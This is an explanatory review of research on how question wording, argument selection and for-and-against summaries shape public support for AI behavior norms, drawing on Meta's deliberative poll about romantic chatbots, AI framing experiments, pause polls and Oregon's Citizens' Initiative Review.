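# How the framing of arguments affects which AI behavior norms the public endorses

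## How AI behavior norms are put to the public, and where framing enters

An AI behavior norm is a rule or default for how an AI system should act. Norms cover, for example, whether a chatbot may give an opinion on abortion, how often it must remind people that it is a machine, and whether it may play a romantic partner. Developers set these norms when they build their models, and some publish them in a written statement called a model specification or constitution. Companies and governments now also ask the public which norms it favors, using methods that range from open comment boxes to weekends of moderated discussion. Psychologists have known for decades that people's answers can depend on how a question is asked. A finding such as "most people oppose romantic chatbots" may therefore reflect both the public's views and how the organizer asked.

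OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which hold until somebody asks for something else. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb. Avoiding abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a roast generally gets one. This distinction complicates public consultation because "Should chatbots do romance?" can mean "Should anybody be able to have it?" or "Should people get it without asking?", and a person may sensibly answer yes to one and no to the other.

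Companies and governments have several reasons to ask the public how AI should behave. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not tell a model which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values, and that a published text gives outsiders something specific to criticize. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of about 1,000 people, starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) similarly argues that companies put values into their models, and that those values should reflect viewpoints from throughout society. Governments have a further reason to consult the public, because a law on chatbots binds every company and legislators answer to voters. Consultation also serves a company's own interests, since the company can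 point to the result when critics object to a norm. This is a good reason to look closely at how it asked.

Companies can settle a norm without consulting the public. In a letter to Meta, US senator Markey (2025) cited a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that deemed it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Reuters reporting relayed by Mind Matters (2025), Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after reporters asked questions. Few people would accept that rule, but it is much less obvious what the public wants from romantic chatbots for adults.

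### Two kinds of framing

To frame an issue is to select certain parts of it and make them more prominent than others. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research from several disciplines, cites the communication scholar Robert Entman, who described framing as a matter of "selection and salience." Researchers distinguish two ways of framing an issue.

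Equivalency framing describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. The classic example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One program saves 200 of them for certain; the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% of participants chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die for certain under one program, while the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble, although the two pairs of programs are identical.

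Emphasis framing stresses one real consideration over another. Flusberg and colleagues report an experiment in which liberal Americans read a message attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. Clinton lost more of their support when the message accused her of violating fairness, a value liberals prize, than loyalty, which matters more to conservatives. The two messages make different charges, so they are not equivalent, and a reader could reasonably care more about one than the other.

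Framing in arguments about AI norms is mostly a matter of emphasis. One organizer may write about loneliness and another about dependence, and both concerns are real. Equivalency framing, which states the same fact in different words, tends to appear when arguments use numbers. In a hypothetical survey, "nine users in ten report no harm" and "one user in ten reports harm" would describe the same result.

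Framing does not always change what people say or do. In one field experiment before the 2008 US election, 95.5% of people whose survey asked about being "a voter" voted, compared with 81.8% of those whose survey asked about voting. Flusberg and colleagues note that later teams failed to reproduce the effect. It is well established that wording can change answers, but researchers have to test whether a particular wording changed the answers to a particular question about AI.

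### One norm in four formats

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot may act as an adult's romantic partner.

A developer could invite open comment, where people write what they like without being given prepared arguments. One person might describe a widowed father who talks to a chatbot every evening, and another might describe a friend who has stopped seeing people. The developer learns which considerations come to mind unprompted, but only from people who chose to write, and someone then has to draw a finding from many comments.

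One way to consult the public on AI behavior norms is to ask people to vote on short statements, such as "Adults should be free to have a romantic chatbot." On Polis, an online tool that works this way, organizers enter some seed statements before the public adds its own. Votes are easy to count, but each is a reaction to one sentence, and people might have voted differently if the wording had been slightly different.

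With a for-and-against summary, participants read a short text that sets out both cases before they answer. Here, one case might be that adults are free to choose their own relationships and that some lonely people find comfort in a chatbot, and the other that users could grow dependent and that the company profits from their attachment. Everyone then answers with the same considerations in mind, though the organizer chose them.

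Or the developer could have a language model summarize the earlier comments, and show participants (or its own executives) a paragraph beginning "Most commenters worried about dependence, while some valued companionship." This saves a lot of reading, but the model then determines what counts as "most" and which minority view is mentioned.

A deliberative poll can combine these elements. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Meta sponsored one such poll in October 2023, which presented three wordings of the romance norm to people in four countries. The table shows the answers people gave after discussion in two of those countries, as reported in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

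| Proposal (shortened) | US: favor / oppose | Brazil: favor / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 72.8% / 13.2% | 78.2% / 9.5% |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 36.6% / 42.6% | 37.7% / 45.7% |
| Users, informed or not, may interact with chatbots as they desire within legal bounds | 41.8% / 37.4% | 63.7% / 22.7% |

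In Brazil, support was 26 percentage points lower for the proposal that mentioned romance than for the broad permission "within legal bounds", though the broad permission would seem to cover legal romance with an informed user. The Brazilian figures also imply that at least 41.9% of participants favored both the broad permission and the limit to friendly companionship (78.2 plus 63.7, minus 100). These views may be consistent, since someone can believe both that users may try whatever they like and that the chatbot should politely decline. The gaps do not measure a framing effect, because the same people rated all three proposals and the proposals differ in substance as well as wording. They do show that a developer could choose which result to publicize, using the first row to announce that the public wants a limit on romance or the last to announce that Brazilians want to be left alone.

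### Where the organizer's choices enter

The organizer can influence the result through the question, the choice of arguments, their strength and order, the named source, and the summary.

Framing enters first through the choice of topic. Meta picks forum topics that it considers significant, difficult and broad, so participants deliberate on what the company regards as open. Framing also enters through the angle taken on a topic. A draft guide from Connected by Data advises organizers to lead with the context over the technology. An organizer following that advice might ask how a town should help its lonely residents, with chatbots as one possibility. Another might ask what chatbots should be allowed to do, with romance as one use. People could bring quite different thoughts to the two discussions.

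Selection includes what the organizer leaves out. OpenAI concedes that the examples it chose for its 2025 survey "shaped the feedback," and that people judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Giving participants no arguments is also a form of selection, because they then rely on whatever they already had in mind.

Argument strength means how persuasive people in a separate sample judge an argument to be when researchers test it beforehand. Without such a test, a text can give both sides equal space but give one side stronger arguments. For example, a summary might say that romantic chatbots relieve loneliness but collect personal information. In the Meta poll, Chang and colleagues found that 45.6% of US participants agreed after discussion that people will feel less lonely with chatbots, while 72.8% agreed that chatbots' need for personal information raises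 privacy concerns. Agreement with a claim is only a rough guide to how persuasive it is, but an organizer who paired these two arguments would probably have written a stronger case against romantic chatbots than for them, while believing the text was balanced.

The order in which benefits and risks are presented is an easily overlooked part of framing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, the public introduction to the same poll, first mentions that chatbots could make people more efficient and revolutionize work, and then turns to misuse, job losses and dependence. Any introduction has to put something first, but an organizer can have half the participants read the risks first and see whether the two groups' answers differ.

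The named source of an argument affects how much people trust it. A reader may discount a case for romantic chatbots, for example, after learning that a chatbot company wrote it. Removing the name may not remove the effect, because readers also guess at a source when none is given. In a study that Flusberg and colleagues describe, conservatives were less likely to oppose an environmental policy when its wording appealed to a need for closure, a trait more common among conservatives. The wording led them to infer that a fellow conservative had proposed the policy, which reduced their opposition.

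Framing can also enter at the last step, when the answers are summarized. Chang and colleagues write that the broad permission in the table won a majority only in Brazil, and conclude that most participants preferred chatbots to have boundaries in such relationships. Their figures also show that more people favored the permission than opposed it in all four countries (47.3% to 32.4% in Germany, 47.5% to 30.8% in Spain). Both descriptions are accurate, but each would give a reader who saw only that one a different idea of public opinion. The same choice between accurate descriptions arises many times when a language model condenses thousands of comments.

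### Informing and steering

A frame can change people's opinions without manipulating them. For example, a person who favored romantic chatbots has a reason to reconsider after learning that the company keeps the conversations. The framing literature contains two readings of such changes.

Flusberg and colleagues defend a charitable reading of framing effects, as "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information." Every message has to take some form, and listeners draw conclusions from the one the speaker chose. They also give more weight to values that a message brings to mind, as the liberals did with fairness. Someone who starts to weigh dependence only after reading about it is reasoning normally.

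Framing can be viewed with suspicion, as a way of exploiting inattention. On this view, people rely on whatever is in front of them, respond to the emotional tone of words and trust what is easy to read. The same review cites evidence consistent with this view. Americans expressed colder feelings toward a group of people labeled "illegal aliens" than toward the same group labeled "noncitizens." Participants also found stories about the health risks of caffeine more persuasive than other accounts, partly because the stories were easier to process, which is not evidence that their claims were true.

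Some framing effects have two possible explanations. For example, people rate ground beef as better tasting when the label reads "75% lean" rather than "25% fat." The word "lean" may merely call up pleasant associations, or shoppers may reasonably infer that a seller who mentions leanness is recommending the meat.

Showing that people responded reasonably to a frame does not show that the frame informed them, though, because a sensible inference can still mislead. In another experiment in the review, participants read about a real study in which girls and boys had done equally well at math. Those who read that "girls do just as well as boys" tended to conclude that boys were naturally better, and those who read the reverse tended to favor girls. The bias disappeared when the sentence was "girls and boys do equally well." The readers who showed the bias were following a normal convention of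 language, that the second group named is the standard of comparison, but they reached a conclusion the study did not support.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges influence by how it changes a person's view. A change may be beneficial when the person has learned the details of a complex policy. Influence threatens autonomy when it works by deception or by bypassing the person's capacity to reason. With this approach, people who disagree about whether romantic chatbots are a good thing can still agree on whether someone was fairly persuaded about them. It is harder to apply, because surveys record that an answer changed but seldom why. One practical check is to show people the competing frame as well. If their opinion stays the same, information is the more likely explanation for the change. If it shifts with each new wording, the survey is measuring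 the effect of the wording.

### Why a comparison group is needed

Researchers have to establish that the format changed people's opinions before they ask why it did. People change their answers between two surveys for many reasons, including the news and having answered the first one.

The Meta poll shows why a control group is needed to measure the effect of discussion. Chang and colleagues report that Spanish participants' support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support rose by 0.38 points in a control group of Spaniards who completed the two surveys without any discussion. The 0.08-point difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The groups also need to be similar at the start. In Germany, their support for this proposal differed by about 1.1 points before any discussion, which makes the later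 comparison harder to interpret.

A control group that does nothing can show only that the whole event had an effect. To attribute an effect to the for-and-against summary, for example, researchers must randomly assign some people to read it and others to answer the same question in another format. The two conditions should differ only in the feature being tested. When Hewitt and colleagues studied conversations with chatbots about policy proposals, their control participants also talked to a chatbot, but about travel. This mattered because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots themselves, and simply using one might have changed what people thought the rules should be.

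## Framing experiments on opinions about AI

Several teams have randomly assigned people to read different texts about AI and then asked everyone the same questions. Some teams asked about general attitudes, such as whether AI is good for society, and some asked about rules, such as whether AI companies should face stricter regulation. Organizers who consult the public on AI behavior norms need to know which rules people support, and texts that greatly changed attitudes often changed support for a rule only a little.

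### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

In May 2024, researchers gave Americans either one of two mock news articles or only a short definition of AI. The first article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All," described how AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, better public safety through facial recognition and teaching tailored to each student. The second covered the same topics negatively, with warnings, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. About 830 people read the first article, 880 read the second and 1,330 read only the definition.

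Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The benefits article made people 0.40 points more optimistic about AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, and the risks article made them 0.80 points more pessimistic. Support for developing AI further rose by 0.24 points after the benefits article and fell by 0.67 after the risks article. Views on regulation changed less. People who read about risks rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than the control group did, and the benefits article produced no clear change.

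These were long, one-sided articles, and the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on one. People who skim would probably change their answers less. An earlier experiment used single sentences with pictures. In that experiment, 58% of people supported AI development with no frame, 59% after reading that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% after reading that it could end humanity.

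Each article also combined several arguments, so the results cannot show which ones mattered. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, tested different risks separately in scenario experiments with Chinese internet users. Scenarios about personal losses of jobs, private data or money reduced acceptance of generative AI more than scenarios about harm to society or conflicts with ethical principles.

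Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other measures. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read nothing. Participants then said whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation and whether the government should subsidize heating and cooling systems that use AI.

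The table compares the two experiments by showing each change from the control group as a percentage of the answer scale's full length. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

| Text | Belief that AI's effects are positive | Support for regulation | Support for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock article on benefits | +6.7 | no clear change | not asked |
| Mock article on risks | −13.3 | +3.5 | not asked |
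| Brodeur and colleagues: AI saves energy | +10.3 | −2.1 (not significant) | +7.7 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI uses energy | −14.7 | +2.7 | −3.1 |

The belief questions covered what participants had just read about, so some may simply have repeated the text. This could explain part of the gap between beliefs and support for regulation. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the text on energy use lowered answers about AI's effect on humanity in general about a third as much as it lowered answers about AI's effect on the environment. People can also accept that AI uses a lot of electricity without wanting a new law.

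Average support for stricter rules stayed positive whichever text participants read. On a scale from −100 to 100, it was about 42 in the control group, and the estimated effects would put it at roughly 37 after the favorable text and 47 after the unfavorable one.

The subsidy is the exception, and probably the most useful result for anyone who writes consultation materials. The favorable text and the subsidy were both about energy in buildings, so readers had a direct reason to support the subsidy. If the same holds for chatbots, an argument about emotional dependence should change answers on romantic chatbots more than an article about the dangers of AI in general.

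Brodeur and colleagues also randomly credited each text to a scientist or to a news report, which made almost no difference. But both are fairly neutral sources, so the result does not show how people would respond to the same argument from a chatbot company.

### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

An organizer might worry that briefing materials on human extinction would make participants less concerned about present problems such as bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each of three groups saw five headlines with opening lines on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that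 only the content would differ between groups.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

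*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that this finding concerns individuals and does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. This matters for consultations, because a company that devotes a whole forum to extinction leaves out present harms, whatever participants think of them. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about support for AI governance and policies, but their article does not report the effect on those answers.

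### Frames designed for advocates

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates on how to talk about AI. It was published by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that helps organizations communicate about social issues. Of the 8,255 people in the research, 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, and the others joined interviews, focus groups or a pilot survey. The experiments tested 32 short messages against a control group that read nothing.

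Some messages changed beliefs about bias. One described AI as an echo of society's biases, and a second version added that it also echoes the interests of powerful people. The version about power raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%. The version without it raised agreement by 1.75%, which could be due to chance. Agreement that AI is unbiased fell by about 4% after a message that AI "amplifies" bias. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few differences like these would appear by chance, so the smaller ones need to be tested again.

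The surveys also asked about specific rules, including a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm and a requirement to check products for bias every year. The FrameWorks Institute's published graphs show changes in beliefs but don't cover support for these rules, so they don't show whether the echo metaphor increases support for yearly bias checks.

The institute wanted to build support for regulation in the public interest and to get people to see bias as a product of society, and these aims shaped which frames it tested and what it counted as success. It recommends telling people that AI lacks consciousness, partly because this calmed fears of an AI takeover in interviews and focus groups. Someone who thinks a takeover is the main danger could see the same result as a reason to avoid that message.

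### Substance and presentation

All of these texts gave people new ideas to consider, but in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the content the same and changed the language. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them." Other groups read texts that differed in the same way but were about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages.

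Human-like language made little or no difference among the 718 participants who read these texts. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks and became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. The evidence on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, but the questions on this differed before and after reading. Because this group's results come from a before-and-after comparison, they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two styles of language. The study did not ask about any rule.

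An older experiment suggests that presentation can still matter. Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm for hiring or lending. In one of their two studies, each with about 500 people, reading an essay that presented bias in AI as inescapable lowered participants' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations. An essay that compared algorithms with biased human decisions raised them by 0.19. Seeing figures that showed the existing process was even more unequal than the algorithm had a larger effect, raising recommendations by 0.65.

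The second study varied the presentation of an expert's report but kept its arguments the same. Some participants read a sociologist's report in an ordinary font. Others read a version with mathematical notation, scientific typesetting and a physicist's name. The scientific version had a stronger effect, by 0.27 standard deviations when it favored the algorithm and by 0.21 when it opposed the algorithm. The participants were managers making a business decision in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the effects may differ in size for the public today. Still, an organizer should probably give both sides of a for-and-against summary the same typeface and equally credentialed experts.

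A single fact can matter more than any of these framings, especially when it is bad news. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which respondents imagined working at a company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. Among AI researchers, 54% supported the project when the question did not mention safeguards, 56% when told that safeguards existed, and 22% when told that they did not. Perhaps researchers who were told nothing assumed there were some safeguards. Leaving a protection out of a briefing may therefore have little effect on support, while pointing out that it is absent may have a large one.

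### Question wording in polls

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when people read only the question, 61% when they first read the case for a pause, and 60% when they first read the cases for and against. Few surveys about AI policy include a two-sided condition, and in this one adding the opposing case lowered support by only one percentage point. However, the arguments were short and the test covered only one proposal.

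Other polls on a pause cannot extend this comparison. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults favored one in the summer of 2025. The question began by noting that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which would last until stronger regulations were in place. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute had organized a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause. The three polls asked about different pauses at different times, so the gaps between them are not framing effects.

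Few pollsters test how their own wording affects answers. The AIMS survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), included some reversed questions but did not compare framings systematically, because that would have made the survey too long. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examined whether the preferences of 1,007 likely voters stayed the same when the wording changed, and concluded that most prefer safety measures to either a ban or no rules.

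The conclusion drawn from a poll also depends heavily on how the pollster groups the answers. The AI Policy Institute found that 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states regulate it until Congress passes federal rules, and 20% would let them do so indefinitely. The institute combines the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Combining the first two would show that about two-thirds do not want states to set their own rules indefinitely.

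Rivalry with China is a common argument against AI rules, and several researchers have tested it in surveys. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that American voters preferred regulation in February 2026 even when told that it might make the country lose its lead. The warning makes this a demanding test of support, but every respondent read it, so the poll cannot show how many people it persuaded. An older experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* compared messages about an arms race. Most had little effect on opinions, though one reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%.

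A two-sided test is informative only if both sides are argued well. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) compared a script in favor of AI safety with an optimistic script for the opposition, and respondents disbelieved many of the optimistic script's health claims. The safety script also benefited from revision after the first round, when the testers replaced one of its arguments with "AI is dehumanizing," which scored much better. A debate between these scripts would be weak evidence of how people respond to the best arguments on each side.

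### Chatbot rules and lasting effects

None of these experiments measured opinions about how a chatbot should behave. A developer could do so by borrowing the design of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which respondents choose between two hypothetical regulations. The regulations differ in whether their stated purpose is safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms develop them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. The developer could describe the same limit on romantic chatbots as a protection for lonely users in one version and as a restriction on adults in another, then compare support for the two.

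The researchers also did not establish whether the effects last. Brodeur and colleagues leave this to future work, and Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session. Even an effect that fades by the next morning can determine the result of a consultation, because participants usually answer right after reading. The developer may then apply that result to its model for months.

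## For-and-against summaries compared with open comment and other formats

A developer that shows people a for-and-against summary about romantic chatbots might arrive at a different norm from one that invites open comments. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to one format or the other and asked them about the same AI behavior norm. The closest evidence comes from a one-page guide to US ballot measures, which researchers tested on thousands of voters, and from websites that sort people's comments into points for and against.

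Two experiments did concern AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), 1,786 people in the first experiment and 2,611 in the second spent ten minutes discussing online whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot named Alex chose arguments from a prepared list that the group had not yet mentioned and added them at set intervals. Participants in these groups raised a wider range of arguments than those in groups without the bot, even when a label disclosed that Alex was an AI. An open discussion can therefore miss arguments that people would use if they saw them. The main outcome was the number of different arguments each person mentioned, not their support for AI in healthcare.

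### How Oregon voters write a ballot statement

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters studies a ballot measure proposed by citizens and writes a one-page statement about it for other voters. *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021) assesses the first two panels, which met in a 2010 trial. The law that set up the trial required a representative sample of 18 to 24 registered voters to meet for five days in a row. Oregon made the process permanent in 2011, and it remains in state law under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*.

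Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2014), in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, followed two panels of 24 people through their week in 2012. On Monday the panelists learned about the process and the measure. On Tuesday the campaigns for and against it made their cases and rebutted each other. On Wednesday the panelists questioned witnesses they had picked from a list that the organizer drew up with the campaigns. On Thursday they heard the campaigns again and began to draft their findings. On Friday they wrote the arguments for and against the measure and reviewed the whole page, which the state later mailed to voters in its Voters' Pamphlet.

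The page includes other material besides the arguments for and against. In 2010 it opened with Key Findings, facts that at least 14 of the 24 panelists considered both relevant and accurate. Panelists who supported the measure then wrote the case for it, and opponents wrote the case against. Most panels have also printed how their members voted.

The 2012 statement on private casinos shows how framing enters even a careful text. One of its findings was that "Economists disagree on the long term economic impact of private casinos in Oregon." Both sides opened their arguments with the fact that the measure would change the state constitution. Opponents wrote that the change would allow more outside influence on gambling, while supporters wrote that it would let Oregonians decide whether they wanted private casinos. A voter who read the page saw both framings together, which is harder to arrange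 with open comment.

### How the statement changed support

In the last weeks before the 2010 election, Gastil and Knobloch ran an online experiment on Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail for repeat drunk drivers. The 431 participants had neither voted nor read the Voters' Pamphlet. The researchers randomly assigned them to read nothing, an introductory letter from Oregon's Secretary of State, the official summary and cost estimate, or the panel's statement. Among participants who had decided how to vote, 40% of those who read the panel's statement planned to vote yes, compared with about two-thirds in each of the other three groups.

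Only 45% of the statement's readers were ready to say yes or no, compared with 56% of those who read nothing or the letter and 74% of those who read the official summary. Together these figures imply that about 18% of all the statement's readers planned to vote yes, against about 38% of those who read nothing or the letter. Slightly more than half of that lost support turned into indecision, and the rest into opposition. A developer that publishes only the yes and no answers to its consultation would hide this kind of change.

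The statement had the most effect on people without a firm view. Among participants surveyed in August who were unsure then, 78% of those who read the statement ended up opposed, compared with 47% in the other groups. Most early supporters kept their position, but fewer did so after reading the statement (71%, compared with 88%). Many people have probably never considered whether a chatbot should flirt with adults, so they may respond to a summary more like the unsure voters than like the early supporters.

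The whole shift can't be credited to the for-and-against format, because the panel's statement was itself critical of Measure 73. The panel had voted 21 to 3 against the measure, and Gastil, in a later article on the research, describes the statement as "a scathing critique." People who read the official summary also received prepared information, but they supported the measure as often as people who read nothing. The experiment shows that a text by citizens who had found serious problems with a proposal could turn readers against it. A statement from a more favorable panel might have increased support.

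In *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) tested later statements, including one from Jackson County, Oregon, on genetically modified seeds and one from Colorado on labels for genetically modified food. The table compares the shares of voters who supported each measure. The figures for Measure 73 exclude undecided voters.

| Measure | What the comparison group read | Support in the comparison group | Support among people given the statement |
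|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 73, longer sentences (2010) | Nothing, a letter or the official summary | 66–69% | 40% |
| Genetically modified seeds, Jackson County (2014) | Nothing | 63% | 75% |
| Genetically modified food labels, Colorado (2014) | The official voter guide | 41.4% | 40.8% (statement plus guide) |

Jackson County is the better guide for a company that wants to inform people without recommending an answer, because the panel there took no vote. Its statement still raised support by 12 percentage points. The experiment's 488 participants came from the 11% of people in a mail survey who had not yet voted or read the Voters' Pamphlet, so they may have been less engaged than other voters and easier to persuade.

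Gastil and colleagues report that reading the statement made people in Colorado less likely to support labels, but the evidence is weaker than their account suggests. They counted people as readers only if they spent at least 30 seconds on the page. Of the 278 people assigned to the statement, the knowledge results include just 104 as readers. People who kept reading may have differed from those who clicked past. The table avoids this problem by comparing everyone in the groups they were assigned to, and it shows almost no difference. Support was 50% among people who read nothing, so the official guide seems to have lowered it by itself.

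Readers do not seem to simply copy the panel's verdict. The Colorado panel had favored labels by 11 to 9, yet support was no higher among people who received its statement. In 2010 a panel endorsed a medical marijuana measure by 13 to 11, and Gastil and Knobloch found in a telephone survey that people who had read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who had not. But those readers had chosen to read it, and the estimate has a very wide margin of error. Still, a statement that combines a narrow endorsement with many complications may leave voters more aware of the complications. An AI company could see the same pattern if its summary described a new freedom for users in one line and the possible harms in detail.

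In a statewide experiment with 954 Oregonians, also in 2014, Gastil and colleagues showed some people a statement with the panel's vote and others the same statement without it. Both groups learned about the same amount. The researchers report outcomes other than knowledge only where they found significant effects, and they report no effect on voting in this experiment. In Phoenix, 224 people could choose whether to read a statement on pensions, and there too the only significant difference was in knowledge.

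### What readers learned

Knowledge is the most thoroughly tested outcome. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 panels in five states, in which 10,872 voters judged 82 factual claims. Scores ranged from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one. Reading a statement raised scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect that was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. On the six measures where this comparison was possible, people who read only the statement answered 50% of questions correctly, compared with 44% for people who read only the official guide.

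The statements clearly improved accuracy on 21 of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyze separately, after correction for the number of tests. No claim showed a clear decline, though three had before the correction. A well-made summary can fail to improve readers' knowledge of many of the facts it covers. An organizer can find out which ones by asking readers a few factual questions afterward.

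Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 measures on which the pooled analysis found no gain in knowledge, although the statement had greatly reduced support for it. An earlier article on the same experiment, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018), reports effects on knowledge, on the values people prioritized and on voting intentions. Since the two analyses conflict on knowledge, it is unclear how much of the drop in support came from learning facts. Some readers may have changed their minds because they weighed familiar facts differently, which a true-or-false quiz would not detect.

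Knobloch and colleagues also compared the statement with ordinary campaign arguments. In 2012 they randomly assigned 400 Oregonians to read one of three texts about a corporate tax measure, or nothing. The texts were the arguments for and against that campaigners had paid to print in the Voters' Pamphlet, the official explanation and cost estimate, and the panel's statement. People who read the statement answered about twice as many questions correctly as people who read nothing. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the statement's readers scored more than twice as high as any other group, including those who read the campaign arguments.

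Presenting two sides is therefore not enough to make a text informative. The panel's page differed from the paid arguments in its authors, its length and its findings section, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The quizzes may also have favored the panel. In the 2010 survey, at least one question closely matched a sentence in the panel's statement, which gave people who read the statement an advantage over people who learned other true things from other texts.

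### Lists of points that the public writes

A panel takes about 20 people four or five days for each question, and a model specification may contain hundreds of norms. *Designing a Personal Voting Guide* proposes an online process that would produce similar findings and arguments without a panel. Researchers at the University of Washington had already moved part of the task online with ConsiderIt, software that lets the public build lists of points for and against a proposal. They launched it in 2010 as the Living Voters Guide, a website about nine measures on Washington State's ballot.

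People in a comment thread mostly respond to each other, whereas ConsiderIt has them work out their own position first. Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, describe how a visitor moves a slider between strong support and strong opposition, then fills in two columns, one for and one against. Visitors can write a point of up to 140 characters or adopt someone else's, and afterwards they can move the slider again. The discussion forum is on the results page. Freelon, Kriplean and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Encounters with Political Difference*, argue that users cannot avoid one side when both appear in the same space, and that a list with one empty column looks unbalanced.

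The software also ranks points in a way that reduces the advantage of a large, one-sided crowd. A point's rank depends equally on how many people adopted it, what share of the people who saw it adopted it, and how evenly it appealed to seven groups, from strong supporters to strong opponents. To measure evenness, the software divides each group's adoption rate by the sum of all seven rates to get a proportion *p*, and the score is −Σ *p* log₇ *p*. A point scores 1 if every group adopts it at the same rate and 0 if only strong supporters adopt it. A campaign could increase the number of adopters by bringing in a thousand strong supporters, but the point would still score 0 for evenness unless other groups adopted it too. Polis rewards agreement across groups in a related way.

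People on the site considered both sides fairly often. Kriplean and colleagues found that 41% of lists with at least one point included both a pro and a con. When users who had taken a side adopted points by others who had also taken one, about a third of their lists included a point by someone on the opposite side. Among positions where people moved the slider both before and after building a list, 47% shifted by at least one of the seven steps. More than half of these shifts made an existing opinion stronger, and 13% crossed to the other side.

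These figures have no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the two columns made people consider both sides more than they otherwise would have. Visitors may have come to the site because they already wanted to hear the other side, and anyone might move a slider after thinking about a ballot measure for ten minutes, with or without the columns.

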